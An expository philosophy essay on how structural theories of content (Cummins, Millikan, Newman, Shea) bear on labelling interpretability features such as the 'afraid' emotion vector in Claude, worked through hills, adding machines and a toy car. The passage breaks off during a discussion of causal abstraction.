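# Structural representation and the labelling of neural network features

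## Vehicles, contents and shared structure

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside the system. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a state stand for one thing and not another. According to structural theories, a state or system of states represents a thing by sharing its pattern of relations, as a street map does with a town. The disagreement now matters in practice because researchers label parts of artificial neural networks, and those labels can be wrong about what the parts represent.

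Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe one such part, labelled "afraid", in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories (12 on each of 100 topics) in which a character feels that emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity from the fiftieth token (a word or a piece of one) onwards. They averaged the recordings for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that are also prominent in emotionally neutral text. The result for each emotion was a vector, a long list of numbers.

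The "afraid" vector behaves much as its name suggests. Text about fear activates it strongly, and it directly makes words like "panic" and "terror" more likely in the output. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain summary of the work, describes another test in which a user reports taking Tylenol. As the stated dose increases to a life-threatening level, activity along "afraid" rises and activity along "calm" falls.

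The researchers claim that the vector encodes the concept of fear, not that the model feels fear. But the Tylenol result fits other labels too. A larger overdose is more frightening, but also more dangerous, more urgent, and more likely to call for a warning in the reply. Someone who had labelled the vector "danger" would have predicted the same curve. The choice of the word "afraid" isn't evidence either, because it was on the list before anyone had recorded an activation. Some fact about the vector and its surroundings has to determine which label is true, and theories of content are competing proposals about which fact that is.

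### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the internal state, or system of states, that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. With a paper map, the lines of ink are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. In Claude's case, the vehicle is a pattern of internal activity and the proposed content is fear.

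Interpretability researchers have tended to use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Iwan Williams, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network, but in the same paper they described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but also applied it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

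Using "feature" for both an internal component and what it stands for hides a gap in the evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question of what a model represents from the question of which of its parts do the representing. A clean, stable pattern of activity is a good candidate for a vehicle, but finding one doesn't settle whether it stands for dogs or for anything fluffy. The phrase "we found the dog feature" makes it easy to miss that this second question is still open. Keeping "feature" for the internal component and "content" for what it stands for removes the ambiguity.

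### Finding a direction and testing it

A neural network consists of layers of units, and for any given input each unit has a numerical value called its activation. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that one can treat the activations of a layer with n units as a single point in an n-dimensional space. Points in this space can lie near each other or far apart, and one region can contain another. A structural theory has to work with these relations.

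A direction is a line through the space, and every activation has a single value along it. That value is the sum of the products of the activation's entries and the direction's corresponding entries. In a layer with just two units, the activation (3, 4) has the value 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors define such directions in a much larger space.

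Researchers often find directions with a probe, a small model that they train to predict some property from a network's activations. A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of a probe for grammatical number. Researchers record activations on sentences with singular and plural subjects, train the probe to tell the two apart, then test it on new sentences. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, specify that the predicted properties are "defined independently from the system". The concept label is therefore in the training data before the probe exists. Success shows only that the information is present. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted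 at random into half of the inputs. They also mention what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful probe could identify objects from retinal activity, though nobody thinks the retina recognises objects.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as closely as possible as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million directions, of which only around 100 are active at a time. After training, a person or another model labels a direction by inspecting the inputs on which it is active.

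An intervention is an experiment that changes an internal state and measures the effect on the output. If erasing the information about grammatical number makes a model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects, the model was relying on that information. Researchers can also add a multiple of a vector to the activations, which is called steering. Sofroniew and colleagues offered Claude pairs of activities and steered with an emotion vector on the words for some of them. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. This is decent evidence that the vectors affect what the model does, but weaker evidence that "blissful" and "hostile" are the right labels, since a vector for plain unpleasantness would probably lower the scores too.

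### Hills and towns

A structure is a set of elements, which somebody has to choose, together with stated relations among them. The post *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* gives a toy case in which a network sorts pictures of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. One can equally describe a layer as holding two variables, redness and cubeness, or four directions, one for each kind of object. A structural theory would have to match different elements with the world depending on the description, even though the network is the same.

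A structural correspondence is a mapping from one structure to another that preserves the stated relations, exactly or approximately. The relations on the two sides can be of different kinds; for example, closeness in activation space might correspond to similarity between colours. An isomorphism is a strict correspondence that pairs every element on one side with exactly one on the other, so that a relation holds between two elements if and only if the matching relation holds between their partners. An automorphism is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. It relabels the elements without changing any of the structure's relations. Every structure has a trivial automorphism, which leaves each element where it is.

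Three hills, Arden, Bray and Corrie, have heights of 300, 200 and 100 metres, and the only stated relation between them is "higher than". It holds for three pairs, Arden and Bray, Arden and Corrie, and Bray and Corrie. There are six ways to assign the three names to the hills, including the original. Swapping Arden with Bray breaks the first pair, because Bray is not higher than Arden. Each of the other four rearrangements also breaks at least one pair, so the hills have only the trivial automorphism, which leaves every name in place. If a network has three internal states with the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 along some direction, and "greater than" is paired with "higher than", then exactly one mapping from states to hills preserves the relation. It sends 0.9 to Arden, 0.5 to Bray and 0.1 to Corrie.

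When three towns are each 10 kilometres from the other two, however, all six ways of rearranging their names preserve the distances, so all six are automorphisms. Three internal states at equal distances from one another can therefore be matched to the towns in six ways, and the distances alone cannot determine which is correct. Labelling one of the states with a particular town's name requires information beyond the distances.

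If two structures are isomorphic, the number of isomorphisms from one to the other equals the number of automorphisms of either. This is because following an isomorphism with an automorphism of the second structure gives an isomorphism, and every isomorphism can be obtained from any other in this way. Less symmetric structures therefore have fewer candidate mappings between them. If the distances between the towns are 10, 10 and 6 kilometres, there are two mappings, because the two towns that are 6 kilometres apart can still be swapped. If the distances are 10, 8 and 6 kilometres, there is only one mapping.

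Even in the favourable case of the hills, structure leaves a good deal open. The count of one depended on pairing "greater than" with "higher than". Pairing it with "lower than" instead assigns the state at 0.9 to the lowest hill and fits equally well. The count also assumed that the subject was hills, but three sisters in order of age, three prices or three doses of Tylenol have the same structure. Counting automorphisms measures how many ways a vehicle fits a domain that somebody has already picked, so it does not narrow down the domains.

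The dose test for "afraid" has this difficulty. The structure it finds is an ordering, and fear, danger and urgency all follow that ordering. The full set of emotion vectors provides more structure, since Anthropic reports that similar emotions have similar vectors. One could compare the similarities among 171 vectors with the similarities among 171 emotions, and a set that large is unlikely to have the exact symmetry of the three towns. Near-symmetry is a more realistic worry, because two emotions with almost the same neighbours could swap labels without making the fit much worse.

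### Other theories of content

The better-known theories of content begin with causes. On causal and informational theories, which Chalmers associates with Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a state represents what normally causes it or what it reliably correlates with. The standard objection is that these theories cannot account for error. Flies set off a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees occasionally do too. If the state represents whatever sets it off, its content is "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. Functional theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, address this by basing content on what the state is supposed to do. Evolution or a history of learning selected the frog's state because it helped catch flies, so the state misrepresents when a bee sets it off. Millière and Buckner apply the idea to language models, with training as the selection process.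 They also report wide agreement that carrying information is insufficient unless the system uses the information.

Structural theories aim to explain how internal states can have content despite little causal contact with what they represent. Many language models have only ever received text, and people write about coconuts when there are none around, so the link from coconuts to a model's internal states is loose at best. On a structural theory, those states may still represent things the system has never encountered, provided the relations among the states mirror relations among things in the world. The theory's main difficulty is uniqueness of content, the degree to which it assigns a vehicle one content rather than many that fit equally well. Williams observes that structural correspondences are everywhere, so without a further condition any structure would count as a representation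 with wildly indeterminate content. He also worries that, in models that have learned only from text, a match with the world may be a by-product of a match with patterns in language, and that the patterns in language may be what explains the model's behaviour. Robert Cummins, who gave the boldest version of the theory, let a vehicle represent everything that shares its structure. Most other structural theorists add a use condition, which requires that the system exploit the correspondence and that its success depend on it.

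### Four questions for a label

Anyone who wants to justify a concept label by shared structure has four questions to answer.

1. Which relations do the vehicle and the proposed content share?
2. How many mappings preserve those relations equally well, counting mappings to other domains?
3. Does the system use the relations?
4. What in fact supplied the label?

For "afraid", the shared relations are the ordering in the dose test and the rough agreement between similar vectors and similar emotions. Very many contents fit the ordering. To tell how far the similarities narrow down the content, someone would have to assign the 171 words to the vectors in other ways and measure how much worse they fit. On use, the steering experiments show that the model's output depends on individual vectors. A structural theory also requires the output to depend on the relations among the vectors, which adding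 one vector at a time does not test. The fourth question is easy to answer here, because the label came from the researchers' list of words, through the stories they had the model write.

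## Cummins's theory, worked through on an adding machine and a toy car

An adding machine has buttons, a display and machinery between them. Numbers aren't physical, so none of its parts is a number, yet the machine adds. Robert Cummins based the first version of his theory on an explanation of how it does this. The explanation appears in *Interpretational Semantics* (1989), a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*. His broader interest was computational theories of cognition, which explain thinking as the processing of internal symbols. He argued that under these theories, representation in a mind is the same thing as representation in a calculator, so he started with the calculator.

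### The Tower Bridge

Addition is a function that maps pairs of numbers to numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The adding machine's behaviour follows a different function, which Cummins calls g. This function maps sequences of button presses to displays, all of which are physical. For example, pressing clear, "3", "+", "4" and "=" makes the display show "7".

An interpretation, I, assigns numbers to these physical states. It assigns the pair (3, 4) to the button presses and the number 7 to the display. The machine adds if, for every sequence of presses x and every display y,

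g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

Pressing the buttons and interpreting the display as a number has to give the same result as interpreting the button presses as two numbers and adding those on paper.

Cummins draws this as London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is g, the causal process that runs from buttons to display. The upper span is addition, which runs from (3, 4) to 7. The towers are the interpretation, which joins each end of the lower span to the matching end of the upper one. If the towers connect the spans for every input, the machine "instantiates" addition and its states represent numbers. Cummins holds that there is no further fact about what they represent. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives a similar definition of a device that computes addition, and notes that it resembles Cummins's.

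The markings on the machine don't determine what its states represent. Suppose an assembler crosses the display's wires, so that the shape "5" lights up for every pair of inputs that sums to seven. The shape then represents seven in the machine, even though a customer would read it as five. Cummins imagines an archaeologist who digs up an adding machine and can't tell how to enter numbers or read the results. The archaeologist has to look for an interpretation under which the machine's transitions correspond to sums.

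The theory also does not require a representation to resemble what it represents. In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, an earlier part of the same book, Cummins describes a diagram in which Galileo used lines to represent times and speeds, and areas to represent distances. A body that accelerates steadily from rest to 10 metres per second over 4 seconds corresponds to a triangle with base 10 and height 4. A body that moves at a constant 5 metres per second for the same time corresponds to a 5 by 4 rectangle. Both shapes have an area of 20, and both bodies travel 20 metres. The areas look nothing like the distances travelled, but geometry constrains the areas in the same way as the laws of motion constrain the distances.

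Galileo chose what his lines and areas would stand for, but on Cummins's view they could stand for it only if the geometry also matched the motion. *Interpretational Semantics* applies this to computer programs, with an example relevant to concept labels. A programmer writing a bridge program might name one of its symbols "K-clubs". If the program fails completely, Cummins argues, the symbol doesn't represent the king of clubs in that system. The name is still evidence of what the programmer meant the symbol to do.

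### Eight times sixteen

The adding machine also multiplies if each state n stands for 2ⁿ instead of n. The "3" button then stands for 8, the "4" button for 16 and the display "7" for 128, and 8 × 16 is 128. This works for every pair of inputs because 2ⁿ × 2ᵐ = 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Cummins's condition still holds if one replaces its plus sign with a multiplication sign and the old interpretation with the new one. Powers of three also work, since 27 × 81 is 2,187, which is 3⁷. Every whole number above one gives an interpretation of this kind.

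A machine limited to whole numbers can multiply only powers of the chosen base this way, but one that accepts decimals can multiply other numbers too. To multiply 3 by 5, the user enters 1.585 and 2.322, the powers to which 2 must be raised to give 3 and 5. The machine displays their sum, 3.907, and 2 to that power is about 15. Slide rules, which engineers used before electronic calculators, work on the same principle. The user slides one scale along another to add two lengths, then reads off the product.

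The adding machine gets a perfect score when we count automorphisms. If an ideal machine never runs out of digits, there is exactly one way to pair its states with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on so that its transitions come out as sums. 1 is the only number whose repeated addition reaches every positive whole number, so the state for 1 must be paired with 1, which fixes the other pairings. But as with the hills, this holds only once someone has picked the domain, and they could have picked the powers of two instead. Max Newman raised a much more general version of this problem against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

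Cummins saw a related danger, that every adding machine would automatically count as a multiplying machine, and found this unacceptable. In his example of a cruder interpretation, the interpreter multiplies the two inputs and declares that the display stands for the result. The display "4" then stands for 4 after the inputs 2 and 2, but for 3 after 1 and 3. Cummins calls this cheating, because the interpreter does the multiplying and ignores the display. He adds that ordinary addition and multiplication aren't isomorphic anyway. Zero times any number is zero, and no number behaves like that under addition.

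Neither point rules out reading the numerals as powers of two. On that reading, the display "7" stands for 128 whether the inputs were 3 and 4 (8 × 16), 5 and 2 (32 × 4) or 6 and 1 (64 × 2), so nobody is ignoring the display. Zero, which spoils the isomorphism, never comes up because it isn't a power of two.

Cummins could raise another objection. He thought isomorphism was too weak a requirement, because x + y is isomorphic to 2π(x + y), but a simple adding machine doesn't compute the latter. The interpretation has to supply the multiplication by 2π. He therefore required an acceptable interpretation to be "direct", meaning that the machine does the computing and the interpretation is relatively trivial. He would presumably say that an interpretation that has to raise 2 to a power isn't direct.

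Cummins also admitted that he could not define directness. Someone could easily get around a ban on calculating by using a lookup table. The ban might also exclude machines he wanted to include, such as one that adds in base 3, because many people would find its displays as hard to translate as the sums are to do. He also considered a function like addition except that Richard Nixon replaces the number five. He rejected it as "cooked up", but conceded that he had no general account of what is wrong with it. Directness excludes some silly readings, but it isn't clear that it excludes the one on which slide rules depend.

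His main response is to accept that contents are easy to come by. A shop's adding machine gives correct totals because its transitions match addition under a suitable interpretation, and the existence of other interpretations doesn't make that explanation any worse. This seems right for the shop, where everyone already knows that the machine is there to produce totals. It is less help to the archaeologist, or to anyone else who opens up an unfamiliar system to find out what its states are about.

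The machine's job doesn't determine which reading is correct. Suppose the display also controls a lamp that comes on when the total exceeds 10. On the powers-of-two reading, the lamp comes on when the product exceeds 1,024, and the machine and lamp together fit both descriptions. Cummins argues more generally that using a result means feeding it into a further computation, which is as open to reinterpretation as the first. He thinks evolution can't settle the matter either, because selection acts on physical structure, which is the same on both readings. A robot built to collect rubbish will collect just as much whether its states represent its surroundings or an isomorphic set of numbers.

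The argument is convincing when the rival interpretations are all numbers, as with the lamp, but less clearly so for the rubbish robot. People keep the robot because it picks up rubbish, so an explanation of why it exists will mention rubbish and needn't mention numbers. Functional theories could use that difference to favour the rubbish interpretation, even if it doesn't affect how the robot's circuits work.

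### Contents and targets

In the second version of the theory, content no longer depends on processing. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, makes content a property of a type of structure, which keeps its content wherever a system puts it. Isomorphism determines that content and, as Millikan summarises the view in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, a representation represents everything to which it is isomorphic, all equally. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, a dissertation that develops a variant of the theory, judges that the positive account changed very little between the two books. On this point, though, the change is large, because in the 1989 version a bug elsewhere in a program could destroy a representation without touching the symbol itself.

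If a vehicle represents everything that shares its structure, it's hard to see how it could ever misrepresent anything. Cummins answers by distinguishing a vehicle's content from its target, which is what the vehicle is being used to represent on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the distinction with someone who mistakes crumpled newspaper blowing down a street for a cat. The target is the newspaper and the content is cat.

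Cummins's own example is a chess program that is considering a series of three moves and needs to represent the position that would result. Because of some fault, it builds a table of pieces and squares that describes a different position, in which the game is drawn by stalemate. It concludes that the moves lead to stalemate and rejects a move on that basis. The table describes the stalemate correctly. The error is that the table's content, the stalemate position, differs from its target, the position after the three moves.

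Targets come from what Cummins calls intenders, mechanisms whose function is to represent particular things. A chess program might have a variable named CURRENT_POSITION, whose contents the rest of the program treats as the current state of the board. The program's design makes the current position the target, and the game determines which position that is. The same table of pieces could be correct in this variable and wrong in another. Similarly, if Pavlov's dog hears a bell and produces a representation of food, it makes no mistake if the mechanism's function is to represent expected stimuli, but it does if the function is to represent current sounds.

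A true statement can still be an error in this sense. Cummins imagines a student taking a multiple-choice exam on how people recognise letters. People recognise letters more easily inside words than alone, but also more easily inside pronounceable non-words. The question asks for the best description of the effect, and the student picks the statement that mentions only words. That statement is true, but it's an error because the target was a different truth.

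Cummins uses the same distinction to answer the charge of too many contents. A vehicle may have endless contents, but it has only one target on any given occasion. The use is correct if the target is among the contents, and otherwise it's an error. In a shop, the adding machine's target is a total, so it doesn't matter that its states also represent powers of two. Cummins adds a proviso, which Millikan quotes, that his usage is harmless so long as it doesn't make content "indiscriminate". Some things have to fall outside a vehicle's content, or every use would be correct.

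### A car steered by a card

A toy car that steers through a maze using a slotted card shows how these ideas work together. In one simple design, the car's wheels pull the card under a pin as it drives, moving the card one centimetre for each metre the car travels. The pin sits in the slot and can only move sideways. When the slot runs down the centre of the card, the front wheels point straight ahead. When the slot shifts left or right, it moves the pin, which turns the front wheels to that side. A card for a maze with two bends could look like this.

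| Stretch of card | Position of the slot | Stretch of corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 cm | centre | 2 m straight |
| 2 to 3 cm | left | 1 m bend to the left |
| 3 to 6 cm | centre | 3 m straight |
| 6 to 7 cm | right | 1 m bend to the right |
| 7 to 8 cm | centre | 1 m straight |

The slot shares much of the corridor's structure, though it isn't a picture of the corridor from above. The stretches come in the same order and have the same relative lengths, and the two bends go opposite ways, as do the two shifts in the slot. The car gets through because of these relations. If the maker had cut the first stretch of the slot at 3 centimetres, the car would hit a wall.

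On the 1996 theory, the card represents this corridor and every other corridor with the same proportions, whatever its size. It also represents the corridor's mirror image, since pairing left on the card with right on the floor preserves the stated relations. It even represents the temperature in a room over eight hours, if the temperature is normal for two hours, a degree above normal for one, normal for three, a degree below for one and normal for the last.

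The target is much narrower. It is whatever maze the car is in, because the card holder's function is to hold a card for that maze. If someone leaves the card in the holder and moves the car to a maze with three bends, the card's content stays the same, but using it becomes an error. This is a neat account of error, and it explains the crash. But people would call the card "a map of the maze" because somebody cut it for that maze and put it in the car. They couldn't have learned from the structure of the slot that the card represents the maze rather than the room temperature.

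### Content that the car cannot use

Ten years later, Cummins gave part of his reason for keeping content so independent of use, despite all the extra contents that result. In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins, Blackmon and colleagues (2006) argue that a representation can have content that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit. They argue that any theory that can support cognitive science has to allow for this unexploited content, and that teleosemantic theories (another name for functional theories such as Millikan's) can't.

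The car illustrates their idea. Only the piece of slot under the pin affects the wheels, so nothing in the car responds to what lies further along the card. Now suppose an engineer adds a second pin one centimetre ahead of the first and connects it to a brake. The car starts to slow down a metre before each bend. The card hasn't changed, so it's natural to say that it carried information about the coming bend all along and that the car can only now use it. A theory that bases content on established function seems to imply that this content appeared with the second pin, or even later, once the pin had proved useful. An animal that learns to make more use of an internal map raises the same issue, because we would like to explain its success by what the map already represented.

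A teleosemanticist can reply that the card already had a useful structure, that this explains why the second pin worked, and that calling the structure "content" adds nothing. This reply has some merit. If unused structure is enough for content, the card also has unexploited content about the room's temperature, and few people would think that helps explain the car.

The example also allows a position between the two. The first pin already fixes how the card maps onto the floor, with a centimetre on the card standing for a metre of floor and left standing for left. Under that mapping, the slot ahead of the pin corresponds to the corridor ahead of the car. So one could count the coming bend as part of the card's content before anything uses it, and still deny that the card represents temperatures. This keeps the attractive part of the argument from unexploited content. But it also means that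 use fixes the mapping, which the 1996 theory doesn't permit.

### Millikan's objections

Millikan suggests reading "isomorph" wherever Cummins writes "representation". Cummins's claim that a vehicle represents everything that shares its structure then becomes the unobjectionable claim that it is isomorphic to all those things. Representation in her sense appears in his theory only when a mechanism has the function of producing an isomorph of something in particular. Her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* had already said much the same, so up to this point she sees mainly a difference in terminology.

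Her more serious objection is that isomorphism can apply to a physical object only after somebody has chosen elements and relations. One could divide a paper map into ink marks, square centimetres or arbitrary scraps, and choose any of countless relations among them. One could even treat the whole map as a single element with a single property, and it would then match any object that has a property. Without some restriction on elements and relations, content really is indiscriminate, and Cummins's proviso fails.

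Fixing the target doesn't settle whether a representation is correct. Millikan points out that a table of pieces could describe any chess position under a suitable rule for reading it. Even if the target is the current position, the table is correct under some rules and wrong under others. In her theory, the "consumer", the part of the system that uses the representation, settles the rule because it is designed to read representations in one particular way. On Cummins's account, the consumer doesn't help determine content. Millikan finds it odd that an application could then be correct even though the system breaks down when using it.

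The same thing happens in the toy car if the linkage is reversed, so that a pin to the left turns the wheels right. With the original card in the original maze, the car now drives into the wall at the first bend. The card is still isomorphic to the corridor, and the corridor is still the target, so by the 1996 definitions the card is correct and the crash must be due to the car.

Cummins could defend this verdict by pointing out that a good map of Chicago doesn't become inaccurate when a driver holds it upside down. But a map has a right way up only because its makers and readers share conventions about north and the symbols for roads, and there are no such conventions for the card. Someone could just as well say that the reversed car is working correctly and the card is wrong for it. Only facts about how the designers meant the pin to steer could settle the matter.

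So function enters the theory in two places. The first is the target, which Cummins himself describes as essentially a functional notion. The second is the choice of a rule for reading the vehicle. Millikan seems to be right that Cummins needs function here too, or at least some fact about use, because without it "the card is correct for this maze" has no definite truth value. Later theories, such as Nicholas Shea's, include a use condition from the start.

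Millikan also argues that Cummins looks for structure in the wrong place. He concentrates on structure inside a single representation, like the layout of a map, but in many systems the important relations hold between different possible representations. A honeybee dances to show other bees where to find nectar, and rotating the dance by 20 degrees changes the indicated direction by 20 degrees. The whole range of dances that a bee could perform matches the landscape, though the parts of one dance needn't correspond to parts of it.

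This matters a great deal for single components that switch on when something is present. Millikan quotes Cummins's remark that any content such detectors keep across different contexts must be "disappearingly small". A detector for lines and a detector for faces may do exactly the same thing when they fire, and almost all the difference between them is in their targets. The "afraid" vector in Claude, considered alone, is similar, since its structure doesn't favour fear over danger or urgency.

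On Cummins's theory, researchers who prefer the label "afraid" would need to know the vector's target, and therefore the function of the mechanism that produces it. The designers of a chess program can supply this information for a variable because they wrote the program around it. Nobody designed the "afraid" vector, so researchers would have to study what the rest of the network does with it to find out what function, if any, training gave it.

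## Newman's objection to Russell, and its return in network analysis

Millikan objected to Cummins that we can't say whether two things share a structure until someone has chosen the relations. The mathematician Max Newman had worked out in 1928 what happens if no one makes that choice. He was criticizing Bertrand Russell's account of what we can know about the physical world, but his argument applies to any theory that relies on shared structure. Researchers who look for algorithms inside neural networks have recently run into a version of the same problem.

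### Three activations and a teaspoon

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that he thought we know both the qualities and the structure of our perceptions, but only the structure of the external events that cause them. Someone who hears three notes rise in pitch knows what it is for one note to sound higher than another. On Russell's view, they can infer that some relation puts the physical causes of the notes in a matching order, but they can't know what that relation is.

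Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as it has enough members. For example, we can pair three internal states, with the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 along some direction, with three arbitrary things, say a teaspoon, the Danube and last Tuesday, in that order. We can then define a relation R that holds between two of these things exactly when the first is paired with a greater activation than the second. The pairing is an isomorphism, because R relates the three things in the same way that "greater than" relates their activations.

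The other five ways of pairing the activations with the three things work equally well, each with a different R. In general, suppose S is a relation on a set A, and f pairs each member of A with a different member of B. Define R so that R(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when S(a, b) does. The same method works for relations among three or more things, and for many relations at once. Members of B can be left unpaired, so the method fails only if B has fewer members than A.

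So the statement that some relation orders the causes of the three notes implies only that there are at least three causes. Demopoulos and Friedman stress how bad this is for Russell, because experiments should settle whether matter consists of atoms, but on his theory the answer would follow from logic and the number of things in the world.

R seems illegitimate because it's just a list of pairs. Newman called such relations fictitious, and showed that excluding them doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we want a relation that connects one object to each of three others, but doesn't connect those three to one another. We can label the first object with a Latin letter and the other three with Greek letters. "Has a letter from a different alphabet" is then a real relation that connects the right pairs.

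Russell could not consistently reply that he meant only important relations. To judge whether a relation is important, we would have to know more about it than which things it connects, and he had said that we know nothing more about relations among unperceived events. He conceded Newman's point but never revised the theory in print. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he already had an answer, because he believed that we perceive some relations, which would let us know more about them than their structure.

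### Relations, symmetries and rival domains

Newman takes the domain as given and asks which relation on it we are talking about. Russell had noticed a different problem, which arises when there are several domains. Geometry describes points in space, but it describes their coordinates equally well, so a theory of space is also a theory of sets of numbers. Russell set the numbers aside because only the physical interpretation is connected with our observations. As Demopoulos and Friedman point out, this doesn't help against Newman, whose rival relations all hold among the same things.

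A vehicle can therefore fail to have a unique content for three separate reasons, and only arbitrary relations are Newman's subject.

| Source of non-uniqueness | What is already settled | Example | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary relations | The domain | Three ordered activations and any three things | All six, each with its own relation |
| Automorphisms | The domain and its relations | Three equally spaced states and three equally spaced towns | All six, with the same relation |
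| Distinct real domains | The relation within each domain | Three ordered activations, matched to hills by height or to sisters by age | One for each domain, with no limit on the number of domains |

*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) gives an example in which the number of structure-preserving pairings depends on which relations are allowed. Four children sit in a circle at a music class, each with a parent. There are 24 ways to pair the children with the adults. If any relation among the adults will do, all 24 pairings preserve the order in which the children sit. If the relation has to be "sits to the left of" for both the children and the adults, only four do: the true pairing and the three that match each child with the adult one, two or three places around the circle from their own parent.

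Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, finds two readings of Newman's argument that differ in a similar way. On one reading, Russell's theory leaves us knowing only how many things there are. On the other, we know the structure of the relations between things but not which things they are, and Lutz considers this knowledge far from trivial.

Besides reducing the number of automorphisms, a richer structure usually rules out rival domains. Many domains contain three ordered items, but few have the same pattern of similarities as 171 emotions. Extra structure doesn't help if arbitrary relations are allowed, however, because Newman's construction can define relations among 171 railway stations that match every similarity among Claude's 171 emotion vectors.

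### Counting only natural relations

The obvious repair is to exclude most relations. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie require the relations among the vehicles to be physical and able to affect what the system does. Alistair Isaac accepts only mappings that causal processes set up. On either view, "greater than" among activations can qualify, since a larger activation affects the next layer differently from a smaller one. The relation R among the teaspoon, the Danube and last Tuesday doesn't qualify, because nothing that happens to any of them depends on it.

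This does answer Newman's argument, but it relies on something other than structure. R has the same structure as "greater than", since the proof built it that way, so whatever makes one of them natural and the other arbitrary must be a further fact, such as a causal role. Newman's remarks about importance made the same point, and they defeated Russell's view because he had denied that we know any such facts. People who study representation have not denied this, and they can examine the network to see which differences in activation have effects.

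It does mean that structure only partly determines content. Collins (2009) accepts this in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, where he calls the trouble with isomorphism theories the "non-uniqueness problem". On his theory, causal history determines which thing a representation is about, and something like isomorphism determines how it represents that thing as being.

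Shea goes further and argues that isomorphism explains nothing in Millikan's theory. Millikan holds that a bee's dance represents the location of nectar according to a mapping rule, and she sometimes writes as if the mapping came first and function merely accounted for error. In Shea's simplified example, one to five waggles go with nectar at 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 metres, so the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. He then shuffles the list, so that one to five waggles go with 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres. If the watching bees had been disposed to fly the shuffled distances, and had regularly found nectar there, then on Millikan's theory the dances would have represented those distances.

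Both lists are isomorphisms, so isomorphism can't favour one over the other. The bees' dispositions and their history of success determine which list applies, and any list that gives each dance its own distance will preserve some structure. Shea intends this as a defence of Millikan against critics who objected that isomorphism is too easy to come by. He replies that her theory never depended on it.

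He does see some advantages in natural relations. The original rule covers dances that no bee has performed, so six waggles would mean 50 metres, whereas the shuffled list has no entry for six. He also thinks some systems exploit a natural correspondence directly. Someone who measures several routes on a map of Oxford and takes the shortest relies on distances on the paper matching distances on the ground. But this correspondence is useful only because the reader can detect distances on paper and cares about distances in Oxford, and neither fact is about structure.

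The restriction to natural relations does not remove the other sources of non-uniqueness either. The distances between towns and the ages of sisters are natural, so the three towns are still symmetrical and the sisters still match the hills.

### Any algorithm in any network

In an approach called causal abstraction, researchers try to explain how a network performs a task by proposing an algorithm and looking for its variables among the network's activations. A common test task is to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One candidate algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the results.

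To test the candidate, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the variable "the left pair matches". They run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. If the left pair matches in only one of the inputs, the answer should flip. The alignment's score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. In practice, researchers train the map to maximize this score.

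The alignment map corresponds to the towers in Cummins's Tower Bridge, but this test is stricter than his because the network and the algorithm must agree even after someone intervenes on both.

Even so, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for the task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

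1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

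The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, the second almost surely holds for transformers (the usual design for language models) before training. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

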